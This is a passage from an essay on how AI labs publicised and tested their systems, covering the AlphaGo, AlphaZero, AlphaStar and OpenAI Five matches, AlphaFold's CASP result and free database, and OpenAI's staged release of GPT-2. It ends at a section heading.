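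Microsoft's own reasons for investing had little to do with games. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked at how far ahead Google was in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Nadella later testified that OpenAI's work on large language models, which by then included GPT-2, had won him and Scott over. He testified after ChatGPT had made language models famous, so he may have given them too much credit, whereas Scott wrote his email about Google at the time of the deal.

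Dota could still have helped OpenAI win the investment in a way that had little to do with publicity. The memo asking Microsoft's board to approve the investment argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build, according to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony. OpenAI had learned to be that kind of customer largely by training Dota bots. Scott had complained in January 2018 that OpenAI only wanted Microsoft for its chips, but eighteen months later, with Google ahead, OpenAI's demand for chips had become a reason to invest.

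## Were the games fair tests?

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a reduced version of Dota 2, in which both teams had to pick from a small fraction of the game's heroes. Players of chess, Go and StarCraft complained about the conditions of their own matches. These complaints are relevant to the labs' motives as well as to how good the programs were. A lab has much more reason to make the test hard if it wants to find out what its program can do than if it only wants a headline.

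### Five kinds of complaint

People complained that the labs changed the rules to suit their programs, weakened the opponent, and played too few games. They also complained that the programs could see or act in ways no person can, and that the human players got no chance to study the programs beforehand.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list seven ways in which a human and a machine can be unequal: what they perceive, how they can act, how much they have practised, what reference material they have, how much computing power they have, whether they get tired or nervous, and how much they know about the world outside the game. Between two humans, usually only differences in perception and action count as unfair. A person who has practised more or calculates further ahead is simply better at chess, but people often object when a machine has the same advantages.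 Canaan and colleagues conclude that for a match to be completely fair, the machine would have to be more or less a human being.

That is probably true, but by that standard no match could be fair. They also mention a more practical standard, from researchers who want robots to play people at football. The conditions should preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots win, most people will agree that they won at football. A robot that won by running at 60 miles an hour would not meet this standard.

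### AlphaGo's short matches

AlphaGo's matches came closest to being fair tests. Go players see the whole board and don't need quick reflexes, and it hardly matters that a human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones. DeepMind didn't change the rules.

The weak point was the small number of games. If two players are equally good, a given player has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, and a 12.5% chance of winning all three games of a three-game match. In the early 1990s, IBM's backgammon program played a 40-game series against a former world champion and lost by a single point. Backgammon needs longer matches than Go because it has dice, but five games is still very few. DeepMind answered this objection the following winter, when an improved AlphaGo won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals.

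Lee Sedol also had little to prepare with. He could study AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, but DeepMind had improved the program in the five months since. In 1997, Kasparov had complained that IBM should have shown him Deep Blue's earlier games. Kasparov had a stronger case than Lee, because IBM's engineers had prepared openings specifically against him, though none of these came up in the match. Canaan and colleagues suggest that it might be fair to give the human a large collection of the machine's games, a summary of its favourite strategies, or even its source code.

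AlphaGo was clearly stronger than the best humans at ordinary Go, but neither the matches nor the online games tested very well whether a well-prepared opponent could have found a weakness in it.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that a successor, AlphaZero, had beaten Stockfish, a free chess program that most top players used when preparing for their games. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play, starting with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

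The match took place in private, and chess players soon found faults in the conditions. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* includes a long comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. He objected to giving each program exactly one minute per move, because Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend longer on them. He also said that DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish, run it with far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, and given it too small a hash table, the memory in which a chess program stores positions it has already analysed.

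Klein reports in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest". Nakamura pointed out that Stockfish needed an opening book, a store of good first moves, to play its best. He thought AlphaZero would have won anyway, but by less. DeepMind declined to comment to Klein because its paper was under review.

AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, so Nakamura was wrong when he told Doggers that it was basically using Google's supercomputer while Stockfish had the equivalent of his laptop. DeepMind had used 5,000 of the chips earlier, to generate the training games. Romstad had a stronger complaint. He called the boast that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training "highly misleading", and four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one.

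DeepMind's reply was to play the match again. The new results appeared in *Science* in December 2018, in Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The main differences were:

| | 2017 match | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | One minute a move | Three hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores, as in a leading computer championship |
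| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that it came out ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Stockfish did better only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time, or about six minutes to Stockfish's three hours.

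So AlphaZero was the stronger program and didn't need a weakened opponent to win. But Romstad was right that better conditions would produce more draws. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%. By the standard formula for chess ratings, its lead shrank from about 100 points to about 52. The chess journalist Albert Silver (2018), in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, called the two results roughly the same, which makes the first match look fairer than it was. But unfairness may not explain the whole difference, because strong programs tend to draw more often when they have longer to think.

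The two programs still used different hardware, and there is no agreed way to correct for that. Stockfish couldn't use the kind of chip AlphaZero needed. DeepMind compared each of AlphaZero's four chips to a high-end graphics card. Albert Silver noted that a card of about the same speed cost $1,200, which is more than most chess players would spend but far less than a supercomputer costs.

### What AlphaStar could see and do

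StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight each other in real time, so fast hands are a large part of the skill. AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in private matches. DeepMind revealed the results in a live stream on 24 January 2019. More than 55,000 people watched it, according to *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (Stokel-Walker, 2019).

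A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move a camera to look elsewhere. AlphaStar received information about everything its side could see at once, although enemy units outside that view stayed hidden, as they would for a person. TLO also had to play as Protoss, an alien race he didn't specialise in. And DeepMind used a different trained version of AlphaStar in each of the ten games, so neither man could learn one opponent's habits.

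DeepMind could point to figures in AlphaStar's defense. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and took about 350 milliseconds to respond to what it saw, Packt reports. It switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much as the humans did. Packt took this as proof that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed or its view of the map.

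Averages can't prove that a player kept to human speeds throughout a game. Suppose a player takes 1,000 actions per minute during a ten-second battle and 136 per minute for the next fifty seconds. The average is 280 per minute, but no human could have fought the battle at that speed. Speed also matters most in battles. According to Canaan and colleagues, the main criticism of AlphaStar was that it was too efficient at controlling many units at once.

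They also cite a defence of AlphaStar's superhuman speed. DeepMind hoped to use its methods on practical problems, where such speed would be welcome, so it was good that AlphaStar had found a strategy that used its strengths. That is a fair point about engineering, but people who watched AlphaStar beat a professional at a strategy game would naturally assume that it was the better strategist, and speed alone might have won some of those games.

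For the live game in January, DeepMind used a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it. One loss does not establish that AlphaStar won the other ten games because it could see the whole map. MaNa had already played five games against such programs, and DeepMind estimated that the new version was still very strong.

In October, DeepMind (2019) announced a better test. AlphaStar now saw the game through a camera and played under tighter limits on its actions, which DeepMind had worked out with TLO's help. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* justifies these limits on the grounds that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the game. AlphaStar's fastest bursts of actions were now substantially slower than a human's. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of officially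 ranked players. This result is much better evidence of strategic skill than the January matches, but it supports a smaller claim, because the best professionals are in the remaining 0.2%.

### Dota 2 with fewer heroes

Limiting the game to 17 of its 117 heroes cut the number of ways to fill two teams of five from about 22 quadrillion to about 5 million. Professionals spend years learning which heroes work well together and which counter others, and most of that knowledge was useless against OpenAI Five.

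OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have been too complicated. Hand-written code controlled the courier, a creature that carries items to heroes, and decided the order in which heroes bought items. Berner and colleagues thought the network would eventually have done both better.

OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical human reacting to something they see. That advantage was small, and the difference in what the two sides could see probably mattered more. OpenAI Five received all the visible information at every step, including each unit's remaining health, while a human has to click on units one at a time to get some of it. Its five heroes also received nearly identical information, so they could act together without talking. An article on the technology site Motherboard,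 quoted by Canaan and colleagues, called these advantages "basically cheating".

Berner and colleagues replied that they wanted to study planning, not vision, and working from images would have required many times more computing power. Those are good reasons for a research project. They also believed the differences didn't significantly bias the comparison with humans, which is harder to accept. One AI researcher who watched the 2018 games thought OpenAI Five was interrupting spells and combining attacks in ways that looked impossible for people.

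The early five-a-side games had even more restrictions. Each hero had its own courier, which the enemy couldn't kill, whereas a normal team shared one that could die. Neither team could fight Roshan, a powerful monster whose defeat often decides a game. Under that summer's restrictions, OpenAI Five beat a team of semi-professionals who ranked in the top 1% of players. Dota players complained, and OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions before that August's championship, The International, but kept the small pool of heroes.

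OpenAI Five then lost twice at the championship, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese stars. The defeats showed that it wasn't yet good enough to beat top players, though its earlier wins might have led people to think it was. The rules had become more normal, but the opponents had also become much better, so we can't tell from the defeats how much the old restrictions had helped.

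OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 in April 2019, but an equally good team would have done so a quarter of the time. Berner and colleagues accepted that one match couldn't show how OpenAI Five would cope with unusual tactics. OpenAI therefore let the public play against it online from 18 to 21 April. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

People abandoned 3,140 games, sometimes straight after choosing heroes, and OpenAI counted these as wins. Leaving them out lowers OpenAI Five's win rate only to 99.0%. But one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, according to Canaan and colleagues, which would be practically impossible if every team had the same tiny chance of winning each game. Either this team was exceptionally good or it had found a weakness. Most teams had little time to look for one, since teams played only two or three games each on average and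 OpenAI ended the trial after four days.

These public games support a much broader claim than the OG match does, namely that in the 17-hero game OpenAI Five could beat nearly anyone who hadn't studied how it played. The games don't show how it would have done against professionals with a month to practise, or with the other 100 heroes included.

OpenAI had been overconfident about such weaknesses before. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that on 20 July 2017 Sutskever told Musk the one-against-one bot was "no longer exploitable" and that unconventional strategies couldn't beat it. Eight days earlier, he had reported that strange play could beat it. At most he could have known that the tricks OpenAI had found so far no longer worked. He also expected the bot to beat all humans within a month, but its debut three weeks later was a match against one player,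 Ishutin.

### The Rubik's cube hand

In October 2019 OpenAI announced that it had trained neural networks to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. A person solving a cube one-handed has to work out which faces to turn, and then turn them without dropping the cube. OpenAI's networks learned only to handle the cube, while a conventional program worked out the solution using an algorithm from the early 1990s.

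The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, objected that most readers would think the networks had learned to solve the puzzle. OpenAI had disclosed the use of the older algorithm, but its opening sentence said it had trained networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube". Canaan and colleagues note that Marcus had made a related criticism of AlphaZero. DeepMind said that AlphaZero learned without human help, but its engineers had built in tree search, and the system couldn't adapt to a variation of a game without more training.

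The hand also failed most of the time on the hardest scrambles. OpenAI reported a 20% success rate on these, which needed 26 turns to undo, and 60% on scrambles that needed 15. Each figure came from ten attempts, so the true rate on the hardest scrambles could plausibly have been between about 3% and 56%.

Marcus was right about the announcement, but OpenAI's networks learned the hard part for a robot, which was handling the cube. Computers had been able to work out solutions for decades. By July 2017, as Sutskever told Musk, the hand could solve a cube in simulation. Solving a physical one took another two years, because real fingers slip and real cubes stick in ways that a simulation doesn't fully capture. The demonstration showed that networks trained in simulation could control a real hand through a long sequence of delicate movements, at least some of the time.

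### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

The best evidence about hidden weaknesses came from Go, five years after DeepMind retired AlphaGo. KataGo is a free Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaZero's and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat KataGo, which it did in more than 97% of games. The new program wasn't good at Go, and amateurs can easily beat it, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out.

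The attacking program won by leading KataGo into serious mistakes. In the best-known version, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although a decent amateur would usually see the danger. Wang and colleagues found that the same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn the attack and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help.

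Unlike Lee, Wang and colleagues could practise against their opponent as much as they liked. This suggests the complaint about having no chance to study the machine was more serious than it seemed in 2016. We can't tell whether AlphaGo had the same flaw, since DeepMind never released it for others to test. But its wins over Lee and Ke don't rule the flaw out, because exploiting it involves playing quite badly, which champions normally try not to do.

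The weakness has also been hard to fix. Wang and colleagues found that it remained even in versions of KataGo with extra training against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. More recently, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* described a way to find situations in which a game-playing program fails, with no need to train an attacker. This makes such weaknesses easier to look for, which helps anyone trying to remove them, but it isn't itself a defence.

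### Research step or publicity choice?

Most of the restrictions make sense as research. Engineers usually start with a simplified problem and add the difficult parts later. OpenAI also had practical reasons to leave out some heroes and to give its program numbers instead of images. If OpenAI had only wanted to look good, it would have kept the easier rules for The International in 2018, or not played there at all. DeepMind also took a risk when it put a new version of AlphaStar into a live game under a stricter rule.

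Publicity better explains when DeepMind announced its results. It announced AlphaZero's win over Stockfish before the paper had been peer reviewed, and AlphaStar's ten wins before testing it under conditions that professionals had approved. In both cases, the better test came nine to twelve months later. The early results were also more dramatic, since an unbeaten match against Stockfish makes a better story than a 57% score, and ten straight wins over professionals a better one than a high ranking. Researchers often publish early results, so the timing needn't have been cynical.

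The choice of opponent also helped with publicity, as it had with the first Dota bot. Playing a champion is a harder test, which is useful for research, but the games open to the public revealed more about OpenAI Five's weaknesses. OpenAI held those games only after the program had beaten OG on stage.

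## Why did DeepMind turn from games to protein folding?

DeepMind's next famous program, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020 it did so well in CASP, an independent contest, that the organisers called it a solution to a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. Players had complained that DeepMind chose the conditions of its own game matches, but it didn't set the conditions at CASP. AlphaFold was also useful to biologists.

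### Predicting a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, which folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so drug designers want to know it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the announcement of the result, traces the problem to the chemist Christian Anfinsen. He argued in 1972 that the order of the amino acids should, in theory, be enough to fix the shape, so a computer ought to be able to work out the shape from the order. But Cyrus Levinthal had estimated that a typical protein could fold in about 10 to the power of 300 ways, which is far too many to check one by one, yet real proteins do fold, some within milliseconds.

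Laboratories measure the shapes instead, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. A single structure can take years, and the equipment costs millions of dollars. By late 2020, biologists knew the sequences of about 180 million proteins but had only about 170,000 structures, or roughly one for every thousand sequences.

Two scientists, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis, started CASP in 1994 to find out how good computer predictions of protein shapes were. A researcher can adjust a program until it reproduces every known shape, but it may still be useless on a new one. CASP avoids this by testing programs only on shapes that laboratories haven't yet published.

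CASP's main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one, find the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of the right place, and average the four percentages. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, a bit less than the width of most atoms. If 60% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 angstrom of the right place, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, its GDT is 82. Moult considers a score of about 90 to be roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

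A prediction can score well and still contain an important mistake. If 95 of 100 amino acids are placed exactly right and the other five are 10 angstroms out of place, the GDT is 95. But if a drug has to attach to those five, the prediction won't be much help in designing it.

### AlphaFold's results

DeepMind came top at CASP13 in 2018, the first time it entered. The hardest category contained 43 proteins or parts of proteins with no similar known structure to use as a template. AlphaFold accurately predicted 24 of them, and the next-best team predicted 14.

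DeepMind then redesigned the system. At CASP14 in 2020, its median GDT was 92.4 across all the proteins and 87.0 in the hardest category. DeepMind beat around 100 other teams, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. Excluding the worst-placed 5% of each structure, AlphaFold's median error was about 1 angstrom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best team. Everyone had improved since 2018, but DeepMind's lead had grown much larger.

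AlphaFold starts by looking up related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only when the other changes to fit, so positions that change together are probably close together. A neural network uses these clues to estimate which amino acids are neighbours, re-examines the related sequences using those estimates, and repeats this until it has a full shape. It also estimates how accurate each part of the shape is.

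DeepMind trained the network with surprisingly little computing power, using the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks. OpenAI had used far more chips for Dota. A university could have afforded similar hardware, though it would have struggled to hire a team like DeepMind's.

### Why proteins, and why then?

Hassabis says he had wanted to work on protein folding since the late 1990s, when a biologist friend at Cambridge told him about it. He thought AI might one day suit the problem. In a 2026 interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, he compared it to Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Abram also asked him about the second game in Seoul, which AlphaGo won because of a move that Go teachers would have told a student to avoid. Hassabis said this was his signal that DeepMind's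 methods were ready for science.

The story is neat, and he told it after winning a Nobel Prize for the work, but earlier evidence supports much of it. DeepMind said in November 2020 that it had spent four years on AlphaFold, so it must have started in 2016, the year of the Seoul match. In 2018, when AlphaFold was still little known, Whipple reported DeepMind's mission as "To solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else", which would at some point require work on problems beyond intelligence itself. Hassabis told him that AI might eventually make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

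He also seems to have wanted a Nobel Prize itself. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* describes him toasting the published Atari result at a company meeting and adding that DeepMind would one day win one with this technology.

Protein folding also suited a lab that was used to games, because it had a score, known competitors and a deadline. Pushmeet Kohli, who founded DeepMind's science team, later described the strategy as choosing "grand challenges" and giving every project a concrete goal. Many important scientific problems have no such score, and DeepMind would have found it much harder to show the public progress on them.

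DeepMind's position inside Alphabet gave it another reason to want a useful result. It was still losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and its leaders had been trying to get more independence from Google. AlphaFold showed that DeepMind could do more than build game-playing systems, though it brought in no money either. No public document shows that Hassabis chose proteins to impress Alphabet, and if he had mainly wanted to please its finance staff, he could have found a project that would make a profit sooner.

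### The announcement

DeepMind published its announcement, "AlphaFold: a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", on 30 November 2020, the day the CASP results came out. DeepMind was careful to say that CASP's organisers had recognised AlphaFold as a solution, and it quoted Moult using the word. It also said its founders had hoped from the start that advances in AI would help people understand basic scientific problems, and that this was now beginning to happen.

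Reporters repeated this theme. Kahn's *Know when to fold ’em* (2020) credited the result to a company "best known for playing games". MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) noted that Hassabis had always described the games as stepping stones to AI that helps people understand the world.

DeepMind publicized AlphaFold in some familiar ways. It mentioned new medicines, enzymes that break down waste, and the coronavirus, and included praise from eminent people, including Arthur Levinson, who ran Calico, another Alphabet company. But scientists with no stake in Alphabet were just as enthusiastic. Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, said AlphaFold had helped his group solve a structure it had been stuck on for almost ten years.

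### Was "solved" too strong?

Some structural biologists thought it was an overstatement to say AlphaFold had solved protein folding. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain gets there, so it leaves open Levinthal's puzzle of how a protein finds its shape so quickly among so many possibilities. Half of its predictions also scored below the median of 92.4, and many proteins change shape as they work, so a single structure doesn't fully describe them.

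DeepMind admitted some of this further down in its announcement, where it listed several things still to learn, including how proteins combine with each other, how they interact with DNA and small molecules, and exactly where the side chains of each amino acid go. Drug designers care about all of these. "Solved" was fair for the problem CASP had set, predicting the structure of a single protein about as well as a laboratory could measure it, but misleading for protein folding as a whole. Most readers would have seen the headline and not the list.

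A more practical complaint was that other scientists couldn't use AlphaFold or check how it worked. In November 2020 DeepMind outlined the method, promised a paper and gave an email address. Without waiting for the paper, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built its own program, RoseTTAFold, working partly from what DeepMind had said in public. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold but much better than earlier academic programs. DeepMind published its full method and code on 15 July 2021, the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper.

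DeepMind had said from the start that it was preparing a paper, though pressure from academics may have sped it up. Publishing the method and code had taken over a year after CASP13. This time it took seven and a half months, which is fairly normal for science. The wait seemed long because the announcement had made the result sound finished.

### The free database

DeepMind then gave away AlphaFold's predictions as well as its code. Biologists had traditionally sent a sequence to a prediction server and waited, sometimes for days, for the structure. At a meeting in 2021, Hassabis and his colleagues were planning a server like this for AlphaFold when they realised that they could predict the structure of every known protein in advance. Hassabis told Abram that he did the sum on his phone. At ten seconds each, 200 million proteins would take one machine about 63 years, so a little over 60 machines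 could finish in a year. He thought this would probably be less work than running the server.

The AlphaFold database opened in July 2021 with about 350,000 protein structures. A year later it had more than 200 million, covering nearly all catalogued proteins. More than 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis says it has been especially useful to people who study crops, or diseases such as malaria and Chagas, because they rarely have the money to measure structures themselves.

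Giving AlphaFold away is a strong reply to the complaint about secrecy. It also makes the project hard to dismiss as a publicity exercise, because DeepMind already had its headlines by December 2020. The gift cost Alphabet little and greatly helped DeepMind's reputation, but it is still just as useful to malaria researchers.

DeepMind also kept a commercial interest. In 2021 it spun out Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company with Hassabis as chief executive, to design drugs using AlphaFold and related systems. Isomorphic has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly, and Hassabis told Abram it was working on 18 or 19 drug programmes. As of February 2026, its cancer drugs had not reached human trials. Knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of finding a drug, as Hassabis says. DeepMind became more guarded once there was a drug business to protect. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3,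 which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, but withheld the code. It released the code for academic use six months later, after scientists had complained.

That October, Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Baker won the other half, for designing new proteins.

### Does a science showcase carry less race risk?

Publicizing AlphaFold probably did little to intensify a race to AGI, at least directly. A company that copied it would get a program that predicts protein structures, which wouldn't bring the company much closer to AGI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, openness is dangerous when close rivals learn how strong they each are, and OpenAI could learn very little from AlphaFold about how close DeepMind was to a general system. Baker's group did rush to catch up, and it produced a second free tool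 for biologists. Even a careless rival in drug discovery would need a regulator's approval before selling its drug.

AlphaFold also threatened nobody's main business, whereas a chatbot could threaten Google's because millions of people might use it instead of a search engine. Ahmed reports that Hassabis responded "This is war" when ChatGPT came out, and nobody seems to have responded to AlphaFold that way.

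A rival AGI lab could learn less from AlphaFold than from AlphaGo. The two systems were equally narrow, and copies of them were equally harmless. But OpenAI's leaders took AlphaGo as evidence for self-play, a method they hoped would lead to AGI. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures instead, and its success depended heavily on knowledge of biology.

The indirect risk is larger. AlphaFold gave people reasons to spend more on AI and build it faster, by making DeepMind more valuable to Alphabet and persuading many people that AI could do enormous good. It also made its researchers famous. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler moved in 2026 to a Google group trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI at AI coding. In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and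 Adler and another AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, were to join him. By late July DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold authors, many of them to projects based on Gemini, Google's large language model.

Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* gives a more reassuring explanation, that AlphaFold had largely done its job and outside scientists were already continuing the work. That may well be true, but researchers who had spent years on a harmless scientific problem had skills that companies in the AGI race wanted, and some of them went to work for those companies.

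### Hassabis on leaving AI in the lab

Hassabis has since said that he would have preferred a slower approach. He told The Guardian that he would have kept AI in the lab for longer and used it for things like curing cancer, according to Crouse's *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (2025). He repeated this on DeepMind's podcast, where he said that a frantic race between companies and countries made it hard to stay scientifically rigorous, according to Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026).

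He gave Abram the most detail. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have worked on the last stages of AGI together, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step. He thought this might have taken ten or twenty years longer. In the meantime, labs could have built other narrow systems like AlphaFold, so that people wouldn't have had to wait for cures or new materials. He also saw advantages in what happened instead, because the public has had time to get used to AI and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss.

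Hassabis was uneasy about the speed of AI development before ChatGPT took the lead. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls an interview a few weeks before ChatGPT's release in which Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things" and compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise their material is dangerous.

But it is doubtful that this worry much affected what DeepMind did. Hassabis says DeepMind had systems roughly equivalent to ChatGPT but didn't foresee how useful people would find them, because its researchers were so aware of the flaws, such as making things up. That is a reason to wait until a product works better, and has little to do with preventing a race. He had also turned down OpenAI's offer to work together on AGI, though accepting would have been a small step towards the cooperation he now describes.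 He may have thought there was plenty of time. He told Abram that he had expected language to need another one to three breakthroughs.

He still speaks of AlphaGo with pride and told her that the Seoul match was in many ways the dawn of the modern AI era. If he is right, the match probably helped cause the race he regrets.

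## Was the GPT-2 announcement a warning or publicity?

In February 2019, OpenAI drew a great deal of attention to its new language model, GPT-2, by describing the harm it might do, whereas DeepMind publicized AlphaFold by describing the good it could do. OpenAI said GPT-2 could write convincing prose and that it was withholding the full version for fear of misuse. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release soon followed, and some researchers suspected that OpenAI had wanted those headlines from the start.

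### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was a direct enlargement of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and trained on more than ten times the data.

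GPT-2 was larger than its predecessor and much better at keeping track of a long passage. One measure of this is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the next word in a long passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6. The previous record was 99, and people score about 1 or 2. GPT-2 was still far behind specialised programs at translating, summarising and answering questions, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

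On 14 February OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the problem.

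Before the announcement, OpenAI emailed some journalists the details on condition that they publish nothing until an agreed time, The Next Web reports. A few news outlets also got limited access to a demonstration version, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months:

| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI provided |
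|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of writing from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on its findings and a model contract for sharing systems with other researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, but it had miscounted.

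### The charge of publicity

OpenAI chose its sample texts by hand. It admitted this in a footnote, and said in the main text that a good sample usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable. A careful reader could work out how selective OpenAI had been, but anyone who saw only the samples would have overrated GPT-2.

Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers that he knew of had. He thought OpenAI had exaggerated the story on purpose. OpenAI had shown drafts of its announcement to several outside academics, including the language researcher Sam Bowman, but reading a draft did not let them test the model. Researchers who had tried GPT-2 could have told reporters whether the samples were typical.

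The Next Web objected to the content of OpenAI's embargoed email, not to the embargo, which is a routine practice. It complained that half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general, so reporters naturally concluded that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. OpenAI said afterwards that it hadn't known the model to be dangerous but wasn't completely sure it was safe.

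Critics also doubted that withholding GPT-2 would stop well-funded groups from building a similar model. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying it. Training the original GPT had taken eight graphics chips a month, so GPT-2, which was ten times larger, would need about 80. Renting those would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with some trial and error, which a government that wanted to interfere in an election could easily afford.

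Facebook's Yann LeCun jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could spread fake news. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in The Gradient, argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research.

### The defence

Howard thought the academics who called GPT-2 nothing special had missed the point. It contained no great technical advance, but it amazed every layperson he had spoken to. He had helped develop some of the methods behind language models and had been warning about their misuse for some time, but most people became concerned only when OpenAI showed them what such a model could do.

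He compared the delay to the practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help people prepare before publishing the details. But he couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release the model, because releasing it would bring malicious use sooner and withholding it would leave ordinary people with fewer defences against those who could afford to build a similar model.

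Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in an essay for The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. One section is headed "Legislation Needs Hype". He thought a flat refusal to release the model would have more emotional force than a promise to release it once the law had caught up. He also thought it was better to have the argument over a fairly harmless model than to wait for a dangerous one. If he was right, OpenAI needed publicity for the warning to work.

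Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a similar reason that August. If researchers ever built AGI, he said, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and someone would have to create them (MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019)). That is a reasonable argument for being careful even with a model that may not need it. But few people who read in February that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release would have realised that the decision was partly practice for handling riskier research later.

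### What OpenAI learned by waiting

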